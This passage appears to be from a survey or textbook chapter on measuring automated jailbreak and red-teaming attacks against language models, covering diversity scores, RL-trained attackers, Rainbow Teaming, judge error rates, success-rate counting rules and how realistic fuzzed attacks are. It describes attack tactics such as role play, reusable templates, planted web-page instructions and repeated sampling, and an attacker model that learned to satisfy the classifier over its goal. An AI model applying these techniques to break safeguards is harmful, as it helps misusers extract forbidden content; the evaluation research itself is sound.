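The simplest measures of variety compare the wording of the prompts. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Self-BLEU uses it to compare each text in a collection with the others. A value near 1 means the texts are close to copies, and a lower value means their wording varies more.

Other measures try to compare meaning. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity then compares two embeddings *a* and *b*:

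$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance between prompts serves as a diversity score.

Either kind of score can improve without the search finding a new weakness. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it for variety. They found that the model could easily earn this reward by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length.

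Changing the subject also increases the distance. Beutel and colleagues give an example of two attacks that both ask for a satirical opinion piece, each about harming a different group of people. The subjects differ but the trick is the same. To stop this from counting as variety, they remove the part of the embedding that represents the subject:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P$$

Here φ(*p*) is the embedding of prompt *p*, and the matrix *P* picks out the directions that the attack goals occupy. Beutel and colleagues calculate these directions from a sample attack for each goal. The part of the embedding that remains after removing them should mostly reflect style.

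Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, the first for subject and the second for style. Two attacks with embeddings (3, 4) and (−3, 4) have a cosine similarity of 7/25, or 0.28, so their cosine distance is 0.72. Without the first number, the embeddings are identical and the distance is 0.

The corrected score suits the purpose better, but it still counts tone and layout as style. An attacker who presents one trick as a memo and then as a poem will score well for style diversity, even if the model fails for the same reason both times.

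### Rewards for novelty

Beutel and colleagues used this distance as part of the training itself. They first assembled thousands of varied goals, then trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a numerical reward. The attacker makes a series of attempts at each goal and sees its earlier attempts. Its reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

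The diversity term is based on one minus the similarity between the new attack and the most similar earlier attempt in the series. The example term keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for that goal, and the length term penalises padding. Because the terms are multiplied together, an attack that works but repeats an earlier one scores low.

They tested several versions against GPT-4 Turbo on goals taken from an Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to provoke unsafe answers:

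| How the attacker worked | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting only, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success and brevity | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Added penalty for resembling earlier batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Reward for specific goals, no diversity term | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Series of attempts, reward for overall diversity | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
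| Series of attempts, reward for style diversity | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

In the second row, where nothing in the reward encourages variety, the attacker succeeded almost every time by writing nearly the same attack again and again. The last two versions succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more diverse attacks. Results varied considerably between the three training runs of each version, so there is only weak evidence that one of these two is better than the other.

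The third row gives results for an earlier technique called curiosity. Its overall diversity score was four times that of the attacker trained for success and brevity, but when Beutel and colleagues read the attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". They say the field has no single agreed measure of diversity, and their reading of the attacks shows why a tester shouldn't rely on a score alone.

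Giving the attacker varied goals also had less effect than one might expect. The success rates in the table come from a general classifier of unsafe text, which doesn't check whether the answer served the assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked this separately, only 3% of the attacks from the last two versions had achieved their goals, compared with 15% for the version without a diversity term. The attacker had mostly learned to satisfy the classifier and ignore the assigned goal, so training on 5,000 goals doesn't mean that its attacks pursued that many different aims.

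A second experiment avoided this problem. The attacks were instructions planted in web pages and other material that the target model reads. An attack counted as a success only if it achieved the specific goal. The version rewarded for style diversity succeeded 35% of the time, with a style diversity of 0.62.

The diversity term is also limited because it compares an attack only with earlier attempts in the same series. An attacker could therefore use the same few styles for every goal and collect the reward each time. Comparing against a longer history may not be enough either. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that existing rewards based on the history of past attacks can encourage diversity at first, but that the effect weakens as training goes on.

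### Grids of harm and style

Another approach is to decide in advance what kinds of variety matter. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. The harms include criminal planning and self-harm, and the styles include role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt the search has found for that combination.

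In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's harm and then its style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares the answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The cell then holds whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

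This removes some of the pressures that narrow GPTFuzzer's search. Each prompt competes only with others in its own cell, so one successful family can't take over just by scoring higher. The search doesn't need a collection of existing jailbreaks, because a language model writes the first prompts from the harm categories. People still supply the list of styles and write examples for each by hand.

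After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two Llama models. That figure shows how many combinations of labels have a successful prompt, so it measures variety fairly only if the labels are accurate. The program assigns the labels before the rewriting model writes the prompt, and no classifier checks whether the prompt fits them. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design because classifiers make mistakes and a rewriting model without assigned labels might neglect whole categories. One of their two success measures requires the answer to fall under the assigned harm, which partly checks the harm labels. Neither measure checks the style labels, so a prompt in the "misspellings" column might work because of role play.

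A full grid can contain little variety. In an experiment on Llama 2-chat 7B, removing the filter that discards prompts too similar to their parents raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, which means the prompts were much less varied. The program had reused highly effective prompts in many cells, which was possible because a single prompt can fit several categories. Even with the filter, prompts in distant cells can become similar, because the program compares a new prompt only with its parent.

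A grid also limits what the search can report. It holds at most 100 prompts, and a trick outside the ten styles has no cell of its own. Each cell holds only one prompt, though other attacks could fit there too. Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. The success rate on the other three grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, using the same categories, 39% of the prompts in the new grids worked.

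### Activity inside the model

The alarm score in NeuronFuzz, the fuzzer that reads a model's internal activity, can't replace comparing texts as a measure of variety. It only ranks templates by how close they are to working and doesn't count the kinds of weakness they exploit, so two prompts with a score of 0.5 may use unrelated tricks.

The score can also improve steadily while the approach stays the same. In each round, the fuzzer replaces up to three tokens (words or parts of words) in a template and tries eight versions. The standard budget of 20 rounds allows up to 160 variants per question, each a small edit of an earlier text. If a template uses a story about a lost child, the fuzzer may find words that make the story more effective, but it is unlikely to replace the story with a different approach.

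The score is even less suitable for measuring variety because Xu and colleagues designed it to vary with the question rather than the template. This is sensible for guiding a search, but it suppresses much of the information that would distinguish one template's trick from another's.

A tester could instead group prompts by the full pattern of neuron activity that the classifier reduces to one number. These groups may or may not correspond to different weaknesses. The neuron-coverage experiments by Ren and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since their measures responded far more to unusual inputs than to inputs that caused errors.

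### Counting tactics

The number of different tactics that work is the measure closest to what most people mean by variety. A tester can sort successful prompts by hand, or use software to cluster their embeddings, and then count the groups. It is hard to decide where one tactic ends and another begins, and a finer division gives a higher count for the same prompts.

AutoRedTeamer shows how unstable such a count can be. An AI agent in the system searches recent research papers for attack techniques, writes code for the promising ones and adds those that pass a test to a library. Another part of the system chooses and combines techniques from the library. Zhou and colleagues write in their main text that the agent added eight techniques, but their appendix lists 13. The 13 include role play and historical scenarios, which another reader might count as one technique because both put the request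 into an invented situation.

The agent did not invent most of the techniques on the list. Zhou and colleagues describe only two as novel. One moves the request into another language or cultural setting, and the other hides it in a puzzle. Both resemble methods that people had already published, such as translating a request into a less common language or putting it into code.

Li and colleagues argue that designing strategies by hand limits attacks to "human-conceived patterns", so they fuzz the strategies themselves to try to get beyond known ones. Their system, Mastermind, holds conversations with a practice model and extracts a general description of the strategy from each successful one. It then mutates and recombines these descriptions, and other language models turn them into new conversations. This could widen the range of strategies, but the number of stored strategies would also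 grow if the system described one strategy in two ways.

AutoRedTeamer can start from broad categories of harm instead of specific questions. To see how varied the resulting prompts were, Zhou and colleagues plotted the embeddings of successful prompts from three randomly chosen categories. The embeddings were spread about as widely as those of a human-curated benchmark. Prompts from PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises one prompt, covered a smaller area. Both systems started from the same prompts, so the choice of subject alone doesn't explain the difference. But the spread reflects distance between texts and doesn't show how many tactics they used.

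Zhou and colleagues also compared attacks proposed by people with those proposed by the agent, using 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Against Llama-3.1-70B, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 75% of requests with only the four human attacks in its library, 78% with only the agent's attacks, and 82% with both sets, although the last figure is 86% in the paper's text.

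The three-point difference between the human and agent libraries is about seven requests, and Zhou and colleagues report no repeat runs. The agent also had more techniques to choose from, many of them taken from other people's research. The result suggests that an agent can assemble a useful set of attacks from the literature, and that combining the two libraries may help.

A high success rate gives little information about variety, because it may depend on very few techniques. Zhou and colleagues also tested individual combinations of attacks on the same benchmark they used for the whole system. The best one joined a jailbreak prompt by a well-known expert to ArtPrompt, the published method that draws words as pictures. This pair of human-designed attacks succeeded on 83% of requests, about as many as the whole system with its full library.

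## How success is judged and counted

Every success rate depends on a judge's verdicts and on a rule for adding them up. Changing either can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even if the attack and the target model stay the same.

### From refusal to full compliance

Yu and colleagues sort a model's answers into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and count both kinds of compliance as jailbreaks. Suppose a template tells the museum's chatbot to talk like a pirate and then asks where the bronze owl is. "Arr, that be a secret" is a partial refusal. "Arr, behind the old clock, but ye should be huntin' for it yerself" is partial compliance, because it tells the child where the owl is but adds a scolding. Without the scolding, it would be full compliance.

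It can be unclear whether a partial answer counts as a successful jailbreak. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, uses a five-level scale with the cutoff between "indirect refusal" and "partial compliance". An indirect refusal can include incomplete information, and partial compliance can include incomplete instructions, so the labeller has to decide how much can be missing before an answer counts as a refusal. The labellers also considered whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

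Automatic judges also differ in what they count as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six of them. The judge from JailbreakRadar, a large comparison of attacks, accepts an answer that stays on the subject, adds something to the prompt, and either gives some of the requested information or expresses willingness to. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the answer, then checks whether they are complete enough. JADES splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. The answer "The ground floor" would probably pass JailbreakRadar's test but fail JailMeter's.

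An answer can also contain forbidden material unrelated to the question. *PAPILLON* (2024), a later fuzzer, uses a small classifier like GPTFuzzer's to look for illegal content, but this classifier does not check whether the content answers the question. PAPILLON therefore sends the flagged answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores them for harm and relevance. By default, PAPILLON counts only answers that score 8 or more as successes.

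### How accurate the judges are

A judge's *true positive rate* is the share of real jailbreaks that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags.

Yu and colleagues measured both for five judges. They labelled ChatGPT's answers to their 7,700 prompts by hand and used the answers to 80 of the 100 questions to train their own classifier, which is a version of the small language model RoBERTa. They then tested all five judges on the 1,540 answers to the other 20 questions:

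| Judge | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 s |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| GPTFuzzer's own classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

Accuracy makes the weaker judges look better than they are. The figures imply that about 35% of the answers were jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been about 65% accurate. The moderation service scored only slightly higher and missed seven out of eight jailbreaks.

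GPTFuzzer's classifier also had an advantage over the others because the test data resembled its training data. The test questions were new, but the answers came from the same model and the same 77 templates, and the same people had labelled them. During fuzzing, the classifier judged answers from Llama-2 and other models to new templates. The table doesn't measure its error rate on those answers.

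Small classifiers do not always identify jailbreaks well. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, reports that one of them missed 74% of jailbreaks, while GPT-4 agreed with human labels 88% of the time. For the same comparison of judges, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that agreement among the three experts who supplied the labels was 95%. Both works recommend a judge with few false positives, even if it makes every attack look somewhat less successful.

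Searching for refusal phrases produces different errors in different studies. The version that Yu and colleagues tested missed about two thirds of the jailbreaks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge missed 13% of the jailbreaks but wrongly counted 53% of the failed attacks as successes. This method can miss a jailbreak when a compliant answer includes a warning that contains a refusal phrase, and it can count a failed attack as a success when an evasive answer contains no such phrase. Which error is more common will depend on the list of phrases and on how the target model writes.

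Mu's comparison is more recent and tests all six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. The first set has 400 answers, including refusals. JADES did best on it, with 92.3% accuracy and a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5%, and the classifier from HarmBench reached 88.3%.

The second set leaves out refusals and has 330 answers, of which people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JADES again had the highest accuracy, at 95.2%. The judge from JailbreakBench, another standard test collection, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were real jailbreaks. By these figures, it flagged about 85 answers, about 30 of them wrongly. When most attacks fail, false positives can make up a large share of the reported successes even if the false positive rate is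 modest.

Mu ran five of the six judges on one shared language model, so the results compare their procedures and may not hold for the tools as released. The first set of answers came from the designers of JADES and the second from the designers of JailMeter, both of which were among the judges compared. JADES did best on both sets, so its lead isn't due only to being tested on its designers' own data.

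### Where the errors fall

Suppose GPTFuzzer's classifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of failed attacks as successes, each independently of the others. A model that always refused would then produce about 14 false successes in 500 queries, and the chance of none would be about one in a million. When GPTFuzzer works on a single question, it stops at the first success, so nearly every question would appear solved before reaching a limit of 500 queries.

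Yu and colleagues ran one test against Llama-2-7B-Chat that started only from templates that had failed on every question. Of the 46 questions, 25 evidently reached the 500-query limit without a flag, using 12,500 queries in total. Each of the other 21 ended at its first flag. Even if all 21 flags were mistakes, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of the answers.

The errors must therefore cluster in certain kinds of answer. Most of Llama-2's answers in that run were probably flat refusals, which are easy to recognise and very similar, so a classifier that gets one right will tend to get the others right. ChatGPT's answers were more mixed because the templates often worked on it. Yu and colleagues say that the answers their classifier got wrong were usually hard for people to classify too.

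The judge's errors cluster on borderline answers, so they have little effect on results for a model that refuses flatly. They matter more once a fuzzer starts to make progress, because mutations that make the model more cooperative also produce more borderline answers. If the judge wrongly counts one of these as a success, GPTFuzzer adds the template behind it to its pool, and templates mutated from that one may produce more false successes.

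*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an idea of how bad this can get. The researchers put 100 questions from HarmBench to four open models, using plain questions and several automated attacks, and ran StrongReject's judge over the answers. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers it had flagged. Only 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful according to the human labels. (The paper prints 78% next to that count, but it also says that answers became rarer as the harmfulness score rose, which fits the counts and not the percentages.)

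Four other judges did little better than chance on a selection of these answers, half of them harmful and half not. HarmBench's classifier, which scored 88.3% on Mu's first set, was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain questions. Much of the gap arises because the researchers chose only answers that StrongReject had flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The audit therefore understates how well judges do on a typical batch of answers. But a fuzzer's reported successes are all flagged answers, so the audit is still evidence about how many of those successes are real.

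Attacks that make many attempts benefit most when failed attempts are wrongly flagged as successes. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a question and tries each version, up to 10,000 times per question in this audit. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags.

One recommendation is to collect several flagged answers for each question instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had a 22% chance of being correct and the errors were independent, ten flags would have a 91% chance of including at least one real jailbreak. The chance would be lower if a single quirk of the target model had caused all ten. Adding more judges helps less, because on some questions nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong.

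It would also help if a fuzzer used one judge to guide its search and another, or a person, to check the successes for the final count. *JailbreakBench* (2024) similarly forbids people who submit attacks or defences from using its official judge during development, so that they can't tune their methods to its mistakes.

### When errors differ between models

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors change a success rate. If a model gives one answer to each question and the judge's error rates are the same for every question, the expected result is

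$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

where *a* is the true success rate, TPR the judge's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The first term counts the real jailbreaks that the judge catches and the second counts the failed attacks that it flags by mistake.

In their example, an attack really succeeds on half of the questions for each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The judge makes the same number of mistakes on each, but of different kinds. The numbers imply that on the first system it catches 76% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of failures:

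$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46$$

On the second system it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%:

$$0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

Anyone who saw only the measured rates would conclude that the first system was safer.

A tester who knows the error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

With the error rates of GPTFuzzer's classifier on ChatGPT's answers, a measured success rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of about 63%. With the error rates from the second system, it would correspond to 50%. The correction therefore depends on the sample of answers used to measure the errors, which has to come from the model and attack being tested.

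Chouldechova and colleagues collect cases in which this probably mattered. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found that their judges often mistook a particular safe way Claude 2.1 answered for compliance, a mistake they rarely saw with other models. In their results for two other models, the ranking depended on the judge. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while with a ChatGPT judge it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

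Judging errors can distort comparisons between attacks. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters, which may confuse a model into giving rambling or invented answers that a judge then counts as successful jailbreaks. Such an attack can score higher than one written in ordinary prose without eliciting more forbidden content.

### One set of answers, four success rates

The formula applies when each question gets one attempt. Fuzzers make many, and there are several ways to combine the results. For example, the 7,700 answers that Yu and colleagues got from Llama-2-7B-Chat with their human-written templates give four different rates:

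| What counts | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Each attempt separately | 1.2% |
| Questions on which the best template worked | 20% |
| Questions on which any of the best five templates worked | 47% |
| Questions on which any of the 77 templates worked | 54% |

The most generous rule, which counts a question as a success if at least one template works on it, can also hide differences between models. ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B both score 100% under this rule, but about 29% of the separate attempts succeeded on ChatGPT and about 74% on Vicuna-7B.

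Papers don't use consistent names for these rules. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, "Top-1" in the GPTFuzzer paper is the success rate of the best single template across all questions. Chu and colleagues, in the study that became JailbreakRadar, use "Top-1" for the share of questions on which any attempt works, where the attack can take a different form for each question. Papers could therefore report both the 20% and the 54% in the table as "Top-1".

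Picking the best template and scoring it on the same questions adds a further bias. If 500 templates each had a 50% chance of success on any question, the best would probably score about 65 out of 100 by luck alone, but only around 50 on 100 new questions. A tester can avoid this by choosing the template on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, as Yu and colleagues did when they tested how well their templates carried over to other models.

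### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that counted success so differently for each attack that the result meant very little. The comparison comes from Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), who proposed an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack keeps the question the same and changes the settings that control how a model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, against 31% for GCG, which computes strings of characters to weaken refusals.

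GCG improved its string over 500 steps for each question, and the model then gave one answer to the final version. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per question. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and the judge assessed only that one. The 89% is therefore close to the share of questions for which at least one of the 392 answers succeeded.

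If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%. When one success is enough, a model that refuses a question 99 times out of 100 will therefore almost certainly count as broken on it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would have sampled 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced as it ran and counted a question as broken if any of them worked.

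They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, drawing 49 answers to each of 100 questions under each setting. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, a single answer had around a 20% chance of being a success under nearly all the settings. But the share of questions with at least one success in 49 answers rose with the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks words other than its most likely ones.

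This can happen because the average doesn't show how the successes are spread over the questions. Suppose that under one setting a model always answers 20 of the 100 questions and never answers the other 80. Its average is 20%, and after 49 attempts it has still answered only those 20 questions. Under another setting it answers every question one time in five. The average is still 20%, but after 49 attempts it will have answered nearly every question at least once. Raising the temperature moved the model some way from the first pattern towards the second. On the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat, the single-answer rate also rose more clearly, so the settings may have a real effect of their own on some models.

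### Asking the plain question 50 times

Repeated attempts can greatly raise a success rate even without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per question. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best method reached a success rate of 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Asking each question once with no jailbreak worked 31% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues simply asked each of the same 160 questions 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. By this measure, most of the 17 methods did worse than repeated asking.

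The 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups used different judges. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high and may produce garbled answers that a judge flags by mistake, especially over 50 attempts. But a jailbreak method with 50 attempts also has 50 chances of a false flag. If repetition and judge errors can together produce 83%, a method's score of 60% is no evidence that its prompts did anything useful.

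If a fuzzer uses up to 500 queries on a question, the natural baseline is asking the plain question 500 times with the same settings and the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline, since it adds random changes to the prompt but has no strategy. If the fuzzer beats both, its templates or its search contribute something beyond extra attempts.

The target model's sampling settings need to match those of the system under test. If the tester makes the model give the same answer every time, repeating a prompt achieves nothing, and a baseline that relies on repetition will look weak. Users of a deployed chatbot that varies its answers can still get a different answer by asking again.

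### Questions that needn't be refused

Plain questions also succeed so often because some of them aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote ten questions for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, between 80% and 94% of the plain questions succeeded at the first attempt. One question in the adult-content category asks how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that no reasonable reading of the policies forbids an answer.

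A review of the ten questions in one category, political activities, compared each with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The other categories were reviewed less closely, so these proportions may not hold for all 160 questions.

Many of the borderline questions begin with "Can you", which makes them ambiguous. A model asked whether it can write persuasive phone scripts for a campaign may just say yes, which seems harmless. When Llama 3 did supply a script, it wrote a bland greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and office. It refused the one question in the category that clearly asked for something forbidden. Chu and colleagues had nevertheless reported success rates of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

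Harmless questions in a test set raise the minimum success rate. Suppose the museum's tester writes 100 "forbidden" questions, but 30 of them are about things like when the treasure hunt starts. Even if the chatbot never revealed a hiding place, it would answer those 30, and a fuzzer would be credited with a 30% success rate on the first template it tried. A better judge of compliance wouldn't fix this, because the chatbot did answer the questions.

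Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness. If jailbreaks succeed more often on questions about adult content than on questions about crime, the tester may have written easier questions about adult content. If both sets came from what real users ask, the difference would show which kind of forbidden answer the model gives more often in practice.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be an accurate estimate. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would call a drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on another. For jailbreak tests, the requirements come down to a handful of checks:

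- Both tests assume the same kind of attacker, with the same access to the model, and draw their questions from the same range of goals.
- Both use the same written definition of a successful answer, and someone has checked that answering each question would meet it.
- Both allow the same number of attempts per question and combine the results in the same way.
- People have labelled a sample of answers for each model and each attack, and the judge's error rates are either similar or corrected for.
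- The difference is larger than chance would produce. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

Using the same judge and software for two tests doesn't guarantee comparable results, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Tests that don't share a judge or software can also be comparable if they define success the same way. For example, testing a chatbot in English and in French takes different questions and perhaps different judges, but the results can still be compared if both tests use the same definition.

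A tester who only wants to know whether a flaw exists can skip these checks, because one answer that a person has confirmed as a violation is enough to show it. The checks are for claims that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger than another.

On GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM scored 98% and GPTFuzzer 28% in a test that used the same questions, query budget and counting rule for both. Judge errors could explain a gap of a few points but are unlikely to explain one this wide. Readers can't tell from GPTFuzzer's 60% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 28% on GPT-4o which model resists jailbreaks better, because those two results used different query budgets and counting rules.

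## Whether generated attacks resemble real misuse

A success rate measures how often attacks work, including attacks that nobody outside a laboratory would write. A developer who wants to know what to expect after release also needs to know how closely the test attacks resemble what misusers do.

### Four checks on realism

An attack can be lifelike in some respects and artificial in others, so it helps to check four things separately:

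- *Attacker:* who the person is, what they want, and how much skill, time and money they have.
- *Request:* what they ask the model for.
- *Wording:* how they phrase it, in one message or over several.
- *Conditions:* which accounts, bans and monitoring stand in their way.

The people misusing the museum's chatbot are children who want the treasure-hunt prize. A child would ask about one object, offer a short excuse and try again after a refusal, perhaps until a parent called them away. A fuzzer that sends the chatbot 500 elaborate stories overnight makes the same request, but its wording and number of attempts are unlike a child's.

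Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, specify all four for an imaginary developer that wants to show its assistant adds little risk of large-scale harm. Their choices are very different from GPTFuzzer's:

| Check | GPTFuzzer's experiments | Example safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can send prompts | A novice with less than $30,000 who spends over two weeks on the attempt |
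| Request | 100 fixed questions | Questions that threat-modelling experts choose to represent real routes to harm |
| Wording | One message built from a reusable template | Anything the red teamers care to write |
| Conditions | Up to 50,000 queries at no penalty | Filters, identity checks and bans, with time added for each ban |

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a 2025 comparison of AI red teaming with the older cybersecurity practice, repeats the criticism that jailbreak researchers leave their threat models implicit and value small gains in success rate over real-world effects. It recommends building attacker profiles from threat intelligence and a system's own logs, and updating them often.

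Bans are awkward to test directly, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open, telling each red teamer when a ban would have happened, and adding the time needed to replace the account to that person's total. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. For example, if a red teamer works for ten hours and would have lost four accounts, and each replacement takes three hours, the total is 22 hours.

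The same accounting would change how fuzzers compare. Suppose a company bans an account after 20 suspicious requests. A search that sends 500 such requests would lose 25 accounts, which would take 75 hours to replace at three hours each. JBFuzz, which averaged about seven queries per question, might solve its first question or two before losing an account.

The choice of requests matters too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of filters that guard a chat model, found that some of its ten target questions were much harder to jailbreak than others. It recommends using questions that malicious actors would need answered.

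People still write the instructions when a program writes the attacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions from five real exercises for human red teamers and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same automated attacker, which produced 22,500 attacks on five open models. Instructions that named either a broad kind of harm or one specific harm led to more successful attacks than instructions at the level of detail in between. Success rates were higher for instructions that included examples and lower for those that explicitly defined harm.

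With only five source texts, it is hard to separate the effect of examples from that of other features the texts share. But whichever feature matters, Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit the harms an exercise can reveal, so its designer largely decides which harms it covers.

### A template that fits every question

Large-scale search tends to make attacks less realistic, partly because it reuses templates. A template has to work with many questions, so it can't mention the details of any one of them, and a believable pretext often depends on those details. For example, a child might tell the museum's chatbot that she is the volunteer who puts the bronze owl back each evening and has forgotten where it goes. This pretext explains why she needs to know about the owl, but it wouldn't fit a question about the riddle on the second floor.

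GPTFuzzer's scoring also favours pretexts that suit many questions, because one that suits only a single question receives almost no reward. Large searches favour single messages over conversations, because a conversation uses several queries and needs a program that can respond to each answer. These tendencies are consistent with the tension Hu and colleagues found between an attack's success and its resemblance to real users' prompts.

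Many real users want jailbreak text they can reuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) study how to detect jailbreaks as they change, and consider only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work with any question. They argue that a jailbreak written for one request takes more effort because nobody can reuse it for another, and they believe that most jailbreaks seen so far are general-purpose. They leave out attacks optimised by a program, which they consider rarer, more expensive and dependent on expertise. If they are right, templates are realistic, but the automated process that fuzzers use to improve them is much less so.

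### What people post and type

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts for *Do Anything Now* from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, most of them labeled as such by the people who posted them, through tags, titles or choice of forum. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, which suggests that most of the posters were amateurs. But the users of 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks for over 100 days, and one of them refined and shared 36 over 250 days.

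The jailbreaks Shen and colleagues studied averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. They grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families, 11 of which had nine or more members. The oldest of these 11 consisted of one well-known role-play prompt and its close variants. People were therefore already doing by hand much of what a template fuzzer does.

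Small changes can also restore a prompt that has stopped working well. After an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had success rates below 10%. The most effective prompts succeeded 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 86%.

This collection is better evidence of how people word jailbreaks than of what they ask for with them. Many of the prompts are templates with a slot for a question, and Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 390 questions they used for testing. The collection also leaves out jailbreaks that people keep private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

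Piet and colleagues considered the collection's labels inaccurate and relabelled its jailbreaks by hand. In the original study, three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. Their agreement shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but the tags that users had chosen could still contain errors.

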